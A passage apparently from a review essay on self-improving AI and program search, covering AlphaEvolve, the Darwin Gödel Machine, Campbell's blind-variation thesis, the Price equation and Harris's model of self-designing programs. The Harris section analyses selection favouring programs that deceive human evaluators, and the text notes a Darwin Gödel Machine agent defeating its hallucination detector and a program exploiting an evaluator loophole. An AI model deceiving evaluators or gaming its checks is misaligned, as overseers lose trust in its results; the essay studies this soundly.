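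*DeltaEvolve* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of selecting programs by score from the effect of showing the model the scores. It compared three versions of a loop modelled on AlphaEvolve. The standard version put the top-scoring programs and their scores into the prompt, the second hid the scores, and the third showed the scores but picked programs at random from the whole history. Performance collapsed with random picking. The paper's explanation is that a score shows how well a program did but not why, while a good program contains code the model can reuse.

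This is close to a comparison that the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments did not include, in which parents are drawn from the archive at random. The result suggests that selection during the search improves the outcome, at least in this kind of program search. It also suggests the model could not make up for bad examples by reading their scores and ignoring the worst ones. However, very poor programs in the prompt may have caused some of the collapse, and a cruder filter might have removed those too.

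Georgiev and colleagues varied the quality of the proposals by comparing an expensive model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much for input and a thirtieth as much for output. On a problem about the overlap of a function with shifted copies of itself, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but it beat the best published result for a few dollars in total, much less than the expensive model cost. More selection could compensate for weaker proposals on this problem. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. A mixture of models sometimes beat the expensive model alone, perhaps because the weaker model added variety.

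Human advice had an even clearer effect. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the sums over evenly spaced terms always stay between −2 and 2. Without guidance, it reached 200 terms before progress slowed. When they suggested trying sequences with a multiplicative pattern, it reached 380 in the same time, still far short of the longest possible sequence, which has 1,160. The goal had not changed, so most of the difference probably came from better-directed proposals. In another problem, telling AlphaEvolve what size of construction was possible led it to find one that size, which it had not come close to on its own.

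AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the 67 problems and improved on several. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that it was good at finding new combinations of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Does it improve itself?

AlphaEvolve changes one part of itself. In meta-prompt evolution, the model suggests instructions for its own later prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these in a separate database. The code that runs the loop, the model's parameters and the evaluator stay fixed during a run.

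AlphaEvolve's results can also feed back into it less directly, by speeding up the training of the Gemini models it uses. That training involves a huge number of matrix multiplications. A kernel, a small program written for a particular chip, splits each multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the tile size, scoring each candidate by the kernel's running time on real TPUs. The rule only affects how the work is divided, so it can't change what the kernel computes. Half of the matrix shapes were used to guide the search, and the other half were held out for testing.

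The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the expert-written rule did, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have saved no more than that, so larger gains would have to come from many other parts of the process.

AlphaEvolve also found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, found that it beat the existing rule, and rolled it out to all the data centres. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit, and the chip's designers checked the change. Google put the kernel rule into production as well, though Novikov and colleagues do not name the people who approved it. AlphaEvolve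 returns its best program to the user and has no step for installing it, so people at Google made the final choice.

This makes AlphaEvolve part of a slow, indirect self-improvement loop that Google runs. The evaluator measured the speed of a kernel, not whether a later AlphaEvolve, running on a later Gemini, was better at finding programs. A 1% saving makes the next model slightly cheaper to train, but more capable only if Google spends the savings on improving it. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said the feedback took months. They suggested that a natural next step would be the more direct route of training new models to match what the old ones could do with AlphaEvolve's help.

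The route through hardware has since grown. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, AlphaEvolve is now a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, and Google has built one of its circuit designs into the chips. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. The review is a company's list of successes, and it gives no figures for how much any of this has sped up Gemini's training or improved AlphaEvolve.

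Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available to businesses in July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Customers still have to provide the test, which Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes as measures of how well the code performs, along with code that already works.

### People revise the evaluator between runs

AlphaEvolve can't change its evaluator during a run, but the user can change it before the next one. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied how 11 mathematicians did this over three months and more than 2,300 experiments. They interviewed the mathematicians, read their messages to the AlphaEvolve team and logged every set-up.

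The mathematicians could describe a problem in a few words and have an AI assistant draft the problem statement, the starting program and the evaluator. They rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. They often started with a short run, watched what happened, changed the set-up and tried again, and only later left a run going for days.

In one case, a mathematician wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. The score depended on the number of cuts in a complete solution, so it did not measure whether an incomplete attempt was getting closer. The mathematician asked about giving partial credit, but warned that slicing 99% of the edges might be a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could move around but still favour complete solutions. Whoever sets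 the partial credit is guessing which failures lead toward a solution, and that guess affects which attempts the search keeps.

Other revisions closed loopholes, such as one that let a program raise its score by redefining the length of a list. The mathematicians also stopped unpromising runs and used good programs as the starting point for new ones. People therefore ran a second loop around AlphaEvolve's own, making directed changes to the evaluator and selecting among whole experiments.

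Bäuerle and colleagues did not compare these mathematicians with a group who had to keep their first evaluator, so we can't tell from the study how much the revisions contributed to the results. The mathematicians also had no strict limits on computing, and people with less computing might revise differently. But Georgiev and colleagues report that experts in a problem always got much better results than other users, and that their own prompting of AlphaEvolve improved with practice. Some of AlphaEvolve's apparent progress from one run to the next may therefore come from its users' growing skill.

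## Could good enough foresight replace selection in principle?

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve both depend on scores because their designers chose to build them that way. A more capable model might need scores less, or perhaps not at all. Psychologists, biologists and philosophers argued about a similar question long before programs could edit their own code, because scientists and inventors also seem to make changes for good reasons.

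Neither their arguments nor the mathematics of evolution rules out steady improvement without comparing variants. But the changes have to be improvements on average, even when the system meets unfamiliar problems. The main objections concern where the system would get the judgement to make such changes and how far that judgement would extend.

### Campbell: foresight is earlier selection

In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all real gains in knowledge come from "blind variation and selective retention". This means trying things without knowing which will work and keeping those that do. He restated the argument in his last paper, published after his death in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997).

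If a system learns something it could not have deduced from what it already knew, it cannot have picked the successful attempt by foreseeing the result. Foreseeing it would have required only knowledge the system already had, so it would have learned nothing new. Campbell concluded that successful attempts are as blind in origin as failed ones, and that the environment determines which succeed.

Variation can be blind in this sense without being random. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton gives the example of a radar sweep in *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015). The sweep is systematic because the beam covers every direction in turn, but it is blind because where the beam points next doesn't depend on where the aircraft are.

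Campbell knew that people rarely search like this. He thought this was because they carry the results of earlier selection. For example, a person who can see doesn't have to find the walls of a room by bumping into them. Vision is a reliable substitute because natural selection weeded out eyes that gave dangerously wrong information. Campbell called such substitutes vicarious selectors. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work, they check new ideas against stored knowledge before the environment can test them. A coding model uses a filter of this kind, acquired in training, when it rejects an idea for changing its scaffold without building it.

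Campbell therefore claimed that every real gain needs blind variation and selective retention. He argued that the shortcuts that save us trials are themselves past gains of this kind, and that each shortcut still involves some blind trial and error, such as trying out ideas in thought.

The weak step is the assumption that foresight is all or nothing. Suppose an engineer gives an edit a 70% chance of helping, and this estimate is accurate. The edit is far from blind, but the engineer still learns something by testing it. Information theory measures the expected amount, in bits, as

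−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the chance of success. This comes to 0.88 bits at 70%, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss, so a well-aimed attempt can still add knowledge. At 99% it is only 0.08 bits. As foresight improves, each test has less to teach, and skipping it usually costs less.

Foresight can replace selection only if the engineer's confidence is accurate. An engineer who is right 70% of the time but feels 99% sure will skip tests that matter, and won't discover the mistake without comparing some predictions with results. So even excellent foresight needs to be checked occasionally, though the checks don't have to be used to choose between variants.

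### Dawkins: why are the inherited changes useful?

The biologist Richard Dawkins reached a similar conclusion in his 1983 paper "Universal Darwinism". He argued that inheriting acquired changes could not by itself explain adaptation, because something has to make the changes useful first.

Skin on the soles of the feet, for example, thickens where it rubs against the ground, and we can imagine a species whose children inherit the thick soles. But rubbing could just as well wear the skin away, as it does with shoes. The inherited change helps only because the body already responds to rubbing in a useful way. Gary Cziko, who wrote a history of these ideas, makes the same point in *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, where he says that Lamarck's theory needed "smart" processes but did not explain how they became smart. Dawkins's explanation was selection. The Cambridge Philosophical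 Society's *Universal Darwinism*, a summary of a talk about his paper, quotes him as saying that only Darwinian selection is "in principle capable of doing the job" of explaining complex adaptations.

An AI system that writes a better editing tool to replace a clumsy one draws on earlier selection, because its foundation model learned from tested code.

But this is an argument about origins. Engineers learned much of what they know about bridges from ones that fell down, yet an engineer can design a sound bridge without building twenty to see which stand. Similarly, past selection may have given a model enough foresight to make its next hundred edits without new selection. The speaker in the Cambridge Philosophical Society talk claims that adaptation always required variation and selection at some point in a system's history. This is weaker than Dawkins's claim, and it is compatible with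 a self-improvement loop without scores.

The origin of foresight also affects its quality. Campbell stressed that beliefs are only "co-selected" by the things they are about, since people also keep beliefs that are easy to express or that help hold a group together. The code in a model's training data also survived for many reasons, including fashion, deadlines and the convenience of human readers. A model's judgments about tools will reflect all of these reasons, some of which have little to do with what helps an AI agent.

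### Guided variation and degrees of foresight

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who built mathematical models of cultural evolution in the 1980s, described a process that improves a population without selecting among its members. They called it guided variation. Suppose every farmer in a village learns a planting date from their parents, shifts it a little toward the date that gives the best harvest, and teaches the new date to their children. If each generation closes a fixed share a of the gap, the gap that remains after t generations is

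gap after t generations = (1 − a)ᵗ × original gap

With a = 0.2, about 11% of the gap is left after ten generations. The planting date improves even if all the farmers start with the same date and have the same number of children, so that natural selection has no differences to act on.

This is a real alternative to selection between farmers, but each farmer still needs some basis for deciding which way to shift the date, such as the size of the last harvest or a general understanding of crops. Richerson and Boyd, in a passage quoted in the preface to *Evolution and Cognition*, credit Campbell with explaining this part. Animals learn useful habits because natural selection has shaped what they find rewarding or painful, so their rules of learning select behaviour in its place. Under guided variation, the testing therefore happens within each learner instead of across the population.

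Several researchers treat foresight as a matter of degree. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton (2013) argues that how "sighted" an idea is depends on how likely it was to come up, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the person already knew about its usefulness. An idea can come easily and prove useful without being sighted, if the person didn't know beforehand that it would be useful. The line-editing tool in the Darwin Gödel Machine came up three times and was useful, but this doesn't show how well the diagnosing model could have predicted its effect. Researchers could find out by asking a model to forecast the effect of each edit before they test it.

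Dietrich (2025), in *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, places evolution, learning and development on a single scale of sightedness. Biological evolution is blind, because mutations arise without information about what selection will favour. Learning is fully sighted, because the learner has a target and can correct its errors, and Dietrich argues that Lamarckian evolution belongs with learning for the same reason. But fully sighted change, he says, works only where information about the target already exists somewhere in the system. Where it does not, we have to take steps in several directions and see which ones help, although the brain's predictions make some steps better than others.

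If Dietrich is right, selection should matter less for familiar kinds of improvement. People have written many file editors and testing tools, so a model can know a lot about them before it builds one, but nobody knew what a better packing of 26 circles would look like. The results so far fit this pattern. ELITE improved a coding scaffold without task scores, while the AlphaEvolve-like loop in *DeltaEvolve* collapsed when it picked programs at random. But those systems differ in many other ways, so this is only weak support.

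Gabora (2013) objects to Campbell on different grounds, using Picasso's sketches for the painting *Guernica* as her example. Each sketch changed the standards by which Picasso judged the next one, so the sketches were never a set of alternatives to choose among. Similarly, an agent that gains a good testing tool can start to find different problems and make later edits with different aims. But researchers can run all the agent's versions on the same tasks and compare them, which is much harder to do with sketches.

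### Boudry and Friederich: more and less Darwinian

Boudry and Friederich (2025) also argue in *The Selfish Machine* that the question is one of degree. They were replying to Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection will make advanced AI systems selfish. Hendrycks relied on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit the differences. AI development could meet all three, but Boudry and Friederich point out that the conditions are minimal, so a process can meet them and still have little in common with evolution in the wild.

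Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which processes differ on dimensions such as how accurately traits are copied, whether small changes have small effects, and how far success depends on an individual's own features. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, small variations pass from parents to offspring. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from competing lineages and sometimes replace a whole design at once. Above all, they have some understanding of what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich argue that a process becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it from the top down, and they expect this to hold for self-improving AI as well as human engineers.

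By these standards, the Darwin Gödel Machine is more Darwinian than ELITE, because it keeps an archive of competing agents while ELITE merges several proposals into a single successor. If every agent in a loop had exactly one successor, agents would not differ in reproduction, so Lewontin's second condition would fail.

However, a less Darwinian process can still involve a lot of selection. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development with animal domestication, where breeders choose which animals reproduce. A dog breeder has plenty of foresight and uses it to choose which dogs to breed. The comparison suggests that intelligent direction often changes what selection favours without making selection unnecessary.

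### Is Campbell's thesis true by definition?

If we define "blind" as "beyond what the system already knows", all new knowledge has a blind origin, whatever process produced it. No experiment on self-improving agents could count against that claim, and we couldn't use it to determine whether the agents need scores.

In *Universal Selection Theory*, Cziko (1995) replies to this objection that Campbell's thesis also has a version that could be false. We can imagine a world in which people gain knowledge through prayer, or by passively absorbing it from their surroundings. Cziko then finds several real cases in which one thing comes to fit another without selection. A locksmith can put a blank key into a lock, look at the marks the lock leaves on it and file the key to match. A new car engine runs more smoothly after its parts have worn against each other. Copying a program onto a second computer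 gives that computer new abilities without trial and error on either computer.

Cziko calls these processes instruction, because the environment or another system directly shapes the result. They are counterexamples to Campbell's third claim, that every shortcut contains blind trials in its own operation. Cziko accepts that Campbell went too far if he meant this literally. But the key only picks up information already in the lock, and the copied program had already gone through long debugging. Cziko thinks Campbell is right about knowledge that is new to the world, and about the origin of the processes that pass knowledge on.

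One of Cziko's examples is backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each parameter of a neural network would affect the network's error. Training then moves all the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. There is no population of rival networks, so this is instruction rather than selection. Foundation models are trained the same way, so only part of their foresight comes from selection.

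Backpropagation also shows that a system can evaluate without selecting. The system uses the measured error to determine the direction of the next change, and it doesn't have to keep or drop any variants. An agent does something similar when it reads that a software package is missing and installs it.

Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, defend a more substantive version of Campbell's thesis. They accept that scientists' guesses look guided, and one of their two explanations is that we sometimes don't see the failures. They borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a swindler tells half the people on a mailing list that a team will win and the other half that it will lose, then repeats this with only those who received the correct prediction. Starting with 1,024 people, the swindler can send one of them ten correct predictions in a row without knowing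 anything about sport. Someone who sees only the successful guesses from a long search could likewise believe that the guesses were guided.

In other cases the guidance is real and comes from rules of thumb that survived earlier trials. Each rule may have been discovered with the help of an earlier one. Stein and Lipton argue that this chain must end in either a blind guess or something innate.

Many defenders of Campbell would add that evolution produced the innate parts by blind variation and selection. Stein and Lipton reject this defense because it makes the thesis trivial. Creatures born with every belief they will ever have would never make or test a guess, but their thinking would still count as blind variation and selective retention because their ancestors evolved. The same problem arises if we say that a self-improving agent depends on selection merely because people selected its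 training data.

A more practical problem, according to Heintz's *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology*, is that blind variation and selective retention are not enough to explain in detail how a culture or a science changes, and looking only for them can lead researchers to neglect other processes. For AI systems, those details include what information the system used to make a change and which alternatives it rejected.

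We can therefore learn little about self-improvement loops from the versions of Campbell's thesis that are hardest to refute with counterexamples. The useful part of the thesis is the warning that foresight reflects past experience and may fail in new conditions.

### Is acceptance by proof an exception?

The Gödel machine doesn't refute Campbell, even though it appears to rely purely on foresight, changing its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Campbell was writing about gains beyond what a system could deduce, and a proof only deduces what already follows from the machine's axioms, including its axioms about the environment. If those axioms give the wrong running time for an instruction, the machine can correctly prove that a harmful rewrite is worthwhile. Somebody had to learn how long the instruction takes, probably by measuring it.

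Requiring a proof before accepting a change is therefore another filter, though it needs no task scores. Finding a proof can also take a lot of trial and error, with a checker rejecting invalid steps, but this process tests proofs rather than working agents.

### Selection and transmission in one equation

In the early 1970s, George Price found an equation that separates the change in a population due to selection from the change that occurs when parents produce offspring. We can use it to state how good a system's foresight has to be to replace selection.

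Take N agents. Agent i has score zᵢ, and its copying weight wᵢ is its number of children divided by the average number, so the weights average 1. On average, its children score dᵢ points more than it does. The average score in the two generations is

old average = (1/N) Σ zᵢ

new average = (1/N) Σ wᵢ (zᵢ + dᵢ)

Subtracting the old average from the new one gives

change = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1) zᵢ + (1/N) Σ wᵢ dᵢ

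The first sum is the selection term. Because the weights average 1, it equals the covariance between weight and score, which is positive when higher-scoring agents have more children. The second sum is the transmission term, the average effect of the edits weighted by each agent's number of children.

Suppose two agents score 40 and 60, so their average is 50. If their copying weights are 0.5 and 1.5 and their children are exact copies, the new average is (0.5 × 40 + 1.5 × 60) / 2 = 55, so selection has added 5 points. If each child is instead an edited copy, and each edit adds 3 points, the new average is 58.

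| Copying weights | Average effect of edits | Selection term | Transmission term | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.5 | +3 | +5 | +3 | +8 |
| 1 and 1 | +3 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | −7 | +5 | −7 | −2 |

With equal copying, deliberate inheritance alone can improve the population, provided the edits help on average. With selection as strong as in the example, the population improves even if the edits do harm, as long as the average loss is less than 5 points. Selection therefore lowers the standard that foresight has to meet, but very bad edits can still outweigh it.

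Selection also needs new variation to keep raising the average. If all the children were exact copies, the selection term would shrink to zero as the weaker agents disappeared. The average could approach 60 but never pass it, because only edits can produce anything better.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any population and doesn't determine which term will be larger. The split also depends on what we count as an individual. Suppose a model thinks of two edits, one worth +9 and one worth −3, and drops the worse one after reading the code. If we count agents as the individuals, the whole +9 belongs to the transmission term. If we count the two ideas instead, their average is +3 and the model's choice between them adds the other 6. The transmission term between agents therefore includes selection by Campbell's inner filters, and a loop with no selection between agents may still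 contain a lot of selection between ideas.

Measurement error can make the gain from selection look larger than it is. If luck accounts for half of the difference between the two agents' scores, their true scores are 45 and 55, and the same copying weights add only 2.5 points. A researcher who trusted the original scores would expect selection to add 5 points and might wrongly blame the edits for the shortfall.

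### Harris's model of programs that design their successors

The Price equation covers one generation at a time. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) asks what happens over many generations when programs design their successors and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive.

In biology, mutations are mostly small, and later mutations can reverse them. A self-designing program, however, might produce a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore arranges all possible programs in an endless tree, where each program may have several possible successors and no line of descent returns to an earlier point.

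The amount of program n in the next generation is

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Here yₘ(t) is the current amount of program m, and Qₙₘ is the probability that m designs n. The fitness fₘ is the computing power that people allocate to m's descendants, which they can base on task results or their own judgement. People control f but not Q, which depends on what the programs do when they run. A program that can never return a successor has a fitness of zero, so the model includes a basic validity check.

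#### Why a program's own fitness is not enough

Suppose program A has a fitness of 2, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. One unit of A produces 2 units in the next generation, and the number stays at 2 after that. One unit of B produces 1 unit, then 1.5, then 2.25, so B's descendants outnumber A's in the third generation.

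Harris measures this long-run growth with the lineage exponent. If Zₙ(s) is the total amount of descendants that one unit of program n has after s generations, then

gₙ = limit of Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s grows

This is the average growth factor per generation over the very long run, calculated as the geometric mean of the descendants' average fitness in each generation. It is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. If a lineage alternates between ever longer good and bad periods, the long-run average may not converge, and Harris then uses upper and lower versions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine similarly evaluates an agent by its descendants' test results, though it has only a few generations of data.

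A program's lineage exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes all the program's descendants. Harris gives an example in which the first program has a fitness of 1 and is equally likely to design a successor with a fitness of 0.5 or 1.5. The next change is 0.25 up or down, then 0.125, and so on. The worse successor's descendants can approach a fitness of 1, while the better one's can approach 2. The worse successor's lineage starts with half the population, but its share shrinks toward zero even though some of its members keep improving.

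#### Why fitness may fall, and what a locked copy changes

Harris shows that fitness can fall even in a system with both intelligent design and selection. If each program designs only one successor, and each successor is a little worse than the last, fitness can drop to zero. People can't select a better program if none exists. In the Price equation, this is a negative transmission term with nothing to offset it.

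If every program has at least a fixed chance η of producing a successor at least as good as itself, the long-run average growth factor is at least η times the highest reachable fitness. For example, if η is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 10, the growth factor is at least 1. This is a weak guarantee, and the population's average fitness may keep going up and down.

Harris gets a much stronger result by assuming what he calls locking, which means that every program has at least a fixed chance η of producing an exact copy of itself that will only ever make more exact copies. If reachable fitness has an upper limit, the average fitness converges to the highest reachable value, and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

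For example, with η = 0.1 and a limit of 10 as before, a locked copy of a program with a fitness of 9.9 multiplies by 9.9 in every generation. Unlocked programs can multiply by at most 10, and at least a tenth of their offspring are locked, so the unlocked population grows by a factor of at most 9. The best locked copies therefore eventually outnumber everything else.

Locked copies resemble the archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which also protects good agents from bad edits. Unlike a locked copy, an archived agent can become a parent again and produce something new. Under the theorem's conditions, locked copies take over the whole population, so almost all the computing power goes to programs that have stopped redesigning themselves.

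In the theorem, the programs' designs determine which fitness levels are reachable. Locked copies preserve good designs, and selection shifts computing power to them. Selection can't raise the limit if no program ever designs anything better.

If there is no upper limit to fitness, locking guarantees much less. A new program may be so fit that its offspring far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and most of those offspring may be useless. In one of Harris's examples, average fitness grows without limit while most of the population has a fitness of zero.

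#### When selection favours deception

People may allocate computing power according to how useful a program seems. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of two parts:

fitness = reward for real usefulness + reward for deception

Deception here means anything that impresses the human evaluators without being useful to them. Suppose usefulness can add up to 8 to a program's fitness and deception up to 2, and some programs can get close to both limits at once. Under the locking theorem, average fitness converges to 10. A population with no deception could not get above 8, and average fitness can approach 10 only if both usefulness and deception rise to their maximum.

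The assumption that programs can approach both limits at once is important. Without it, deception spreads when it adds more reward than it takes away from usefulness. Suppose honest programs can reach 8, while deceptive ones get at most 7 for usefulness and 2 for deception. The deceptive programs win with 9, although they are less useful. If deception reduced the reward for usefulness to 5, they would reach only 7 and the honest programs would win.

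Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people, but programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, as the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it defeated its automated hallucination detector. A low average level of bad behaviour may not make a population of programs safe either, if a single program can cause a catastrophe.

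#### Limits of the model

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Programs in it do not communicate, form alliances or adapt their designs to what other programs and people are doing. Lineages can't merge either, so the model leaves out the kind of mixing of ideas found in ELITE and AlphaEvolve.

The theorems also describe what happens eventually, without giving the number of generations it takes. The equation tracks average amounts, as if the population were very large. A real search may have only 80 agents, so a promising lineage can die out by chance before its advantage shows.

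Harris's model also doesn't show whether selection is necessary. If people gave the same computing power to every program that can produce a successor, there would be no selection for quality among them. The programs could still get better or worse, depending entirely on the designs that Q describes. Harris doesn't specify Q, so his theorems don't show how often a real AI model's edits are improvements, or whether that rate falls as the edits accumulate.

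## How much of the gain comes from selecting during the search?

Developers can measure how much a real search needs selection by choosing parents without using scores and seeing how much worse the results get. Many skip this comparison. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 studies of systems that evolve code and settings for recommendation and ranking, none of which included a random search with the same budget. Without one, a rising score may only show that the system generated many programs and kept the best.

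### Two searches that choose parents without scores

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares evolutionary systems with two much simpler searches. In independent sampling, a model repeatedly writes a program from scratch, given only the problem. In conditioned sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, and each prompt for the next batch includes a few programs picked at random from those that ran successfully. A poor program that runs is as likely to be picked as the best one.

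Each method had a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. This paid for about 2,000 programs with independent sampling and 1,200 with conditioned sampling, which restarted from scratch after every ten batches. Because AlphaEvolve is not fully open to outside researchers, the main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and prompts with little expert advice.

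| Type of problem | Budget | Opponent | Independent sampling did at least as well | Conditioned sampling did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Kaggle contests | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| ALE-Bench LITE | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Agent scaffolds | 50 working scaffolds | ShinkaEvolve, ADAS | No clear difference from ShinkaEvolve | Not tested |

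Conditioned sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine mathematical problems. It fell far short on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres, both simple searches found 438, and ShinkaEvolve found 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so this gap doesn't show that its way of choosing parents was better.

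In Kaggle contests, where entrants train models to make predictions from data, conditioned sampling would have won five medals of silver or better. AIDE, an evolutionary system built for these contests, would have won three. But first drafts almost never ran, so Gideoni and colleagues had both simple searches debug each program until it ran. The model needed error messages here, even though the search didn't use scores to choose parents.

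ALE-Bench LITE consists of ten hard optimisation problems from programming contests. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may have lost because it makes one program at a time and can follow a poor early idea for too long. Its small edits may also be a bad use of a budget of only 50 programs.

ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each mathematical problem, so these results are better evidence of rough equality than of any ranking. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable single runs can be. On a task about planning cheap data transfers, an evolutionary method called EvoX came last of three methods with one run each, but first with forty runs each.

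Conditioned sampling succeeded, but in *DeltaEvolve* performance collapsed when the loop picked programs at random. Those random picks came from the whole history, while conditioned sampling used only programs from the latest batch, and only those that had run. That crude filter and the regular restarts may have been enough to avoid a collapse, although the tasks and models also differed.

Conditioned sampling also made some use of scores, so only independent sampling kept them out of the search completely. On the mathematical problems, the conditioned prompt showed the bound each earlier program had reached, so the model could build on the best of the three it saw.

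### The winner still came from a score

Using scores to guide the search added little in these tests, but every method still used selection at the end, when it compared its programs and picked the best by the bound itself or by performance on a validation set.

A small calculation shows why the final pick matters so much. If each proposal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

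expected number of trials until the first success = 1/p

A proposer that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100 trials on average, and one that succeeds 20% of the time needs five, but someone still has to recognise the success. Without a test, the user has to pick a program blindly, and the chance of picking a good one equals the proposer's success rate, however many programs there are. For example, if one program in 500 reaches the best known bound, a batch of 2,000 has a 98% chance of containing at least one that does, but a program picked blindly from the batch has only a 0.2% chance of being one.

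When the proposer is better, a program that passes an imperfect test is also more likely to be good. Suppose a test passes every good program and 5% of bad ones. If 1% of 1,000 proposals are good (p = 1%), the test passes 10 good programs and about 50 bad ones, so one in six accepted programs is good. With p = 20%, it passes 200 good programs and 40 bad ones, so five in six are good. As p approaches 100%, there are fewer bad programs for the test to reject.

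The success of independent sampling shows that many fresh attempts, with a reliable way to choose among them, can work as well as attempts that build on earlier ones. It is not evidence that deliberate inheritance works, because independent sampling, like the "no evolution" version of AlphaEvolve, drops inheritance as well as selection during the search.

*Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) reports a similar result for equation discovery, which means finding a formula that fits a set of data. With the same number of model calls, proposals based on earlier formulas did no better than fresh ones. The paper's method collects fresh formulas, splits them into terms and then searches once for the set of terms that best fits the training data. It selects only after the model has finished proposing, and it selects individual terms instead of whole formulas.

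### A noisy test picks lucky scaffolds

It is easy to recognise a good circle packing and much harder to recognise a good agent. Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and an older system called ADAS to design scaffolds for a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, which answered questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each search tested its scaffolds three times on the 30 questions from 2024, and the researchers then tested the winners on the questions from 2025.

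Every winner's accuracy fell by more than 10% on the new questions. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole drop, because a simple hand-written scaffold lost only about 5%. This scaffold, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, also beat every scaffold the searches had found.

Luck in the tests can account for much of the difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a score to 0.5 percentage points would take more than 60 attempts at each question. This implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three attempts. If 50 equally good scaffolds were tested with three attempts per question, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average.

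When the researchers retested the winning scaffolds ten times, a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run of the scaffold found by independent sampling. The earlier tests had made independent sampling look better.

They then improved how they chose the final scaffold. They gave every scaffold a short test and the top 20% a longer one, then picked the scaffold most likely to beat all the others in a single run. This takes about half as much testing as giving every scaffold the longer test. With this procedure, independent sampling produced a scaffold that beat all the earlier winners and did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. Improving the final choice helped more than using scores to guide the search had, without any change to how the model proposed scaffolds.

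### Changing the problem helped more than changing the search

One of the nine mathematical problems, the uncertainty inequality, is about how far a function and its Fourier transform can both be squeezed toward zero, in a certain sense. AlphaEvolve and all three methods tested by Gideoni and colleagues improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better). All of them built the function from the same four polynomials, so they had only a few numbers to adjust.

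Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple searches reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times the gain from searching with the old formulation.

Restricting the packing problem had the opposite effect. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods got stuck at the same total radius of 2.514. As in Harris's model, selection could not raise the limit on what the programs could reach.

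The results also depended on the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three without them. The same hints made both simple searches slightly worse, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers had written them to correct that system's typical mistakes.

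People outside the loop supplied the formulations and the hints. These were directed changes in the sense used here, but the systems could not have made them on their own.

### What the edits inside a search look like

Final scores don't show how well aimed the individual edits were. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of the full records of 121 runs. The runs cover four evolutionary systems, five models, six mathematical tasks and ten ALE-Bench problems, and each lasts 100 rounds of search. A companion program, EvoReplay, can return to any point in a run and try something different.

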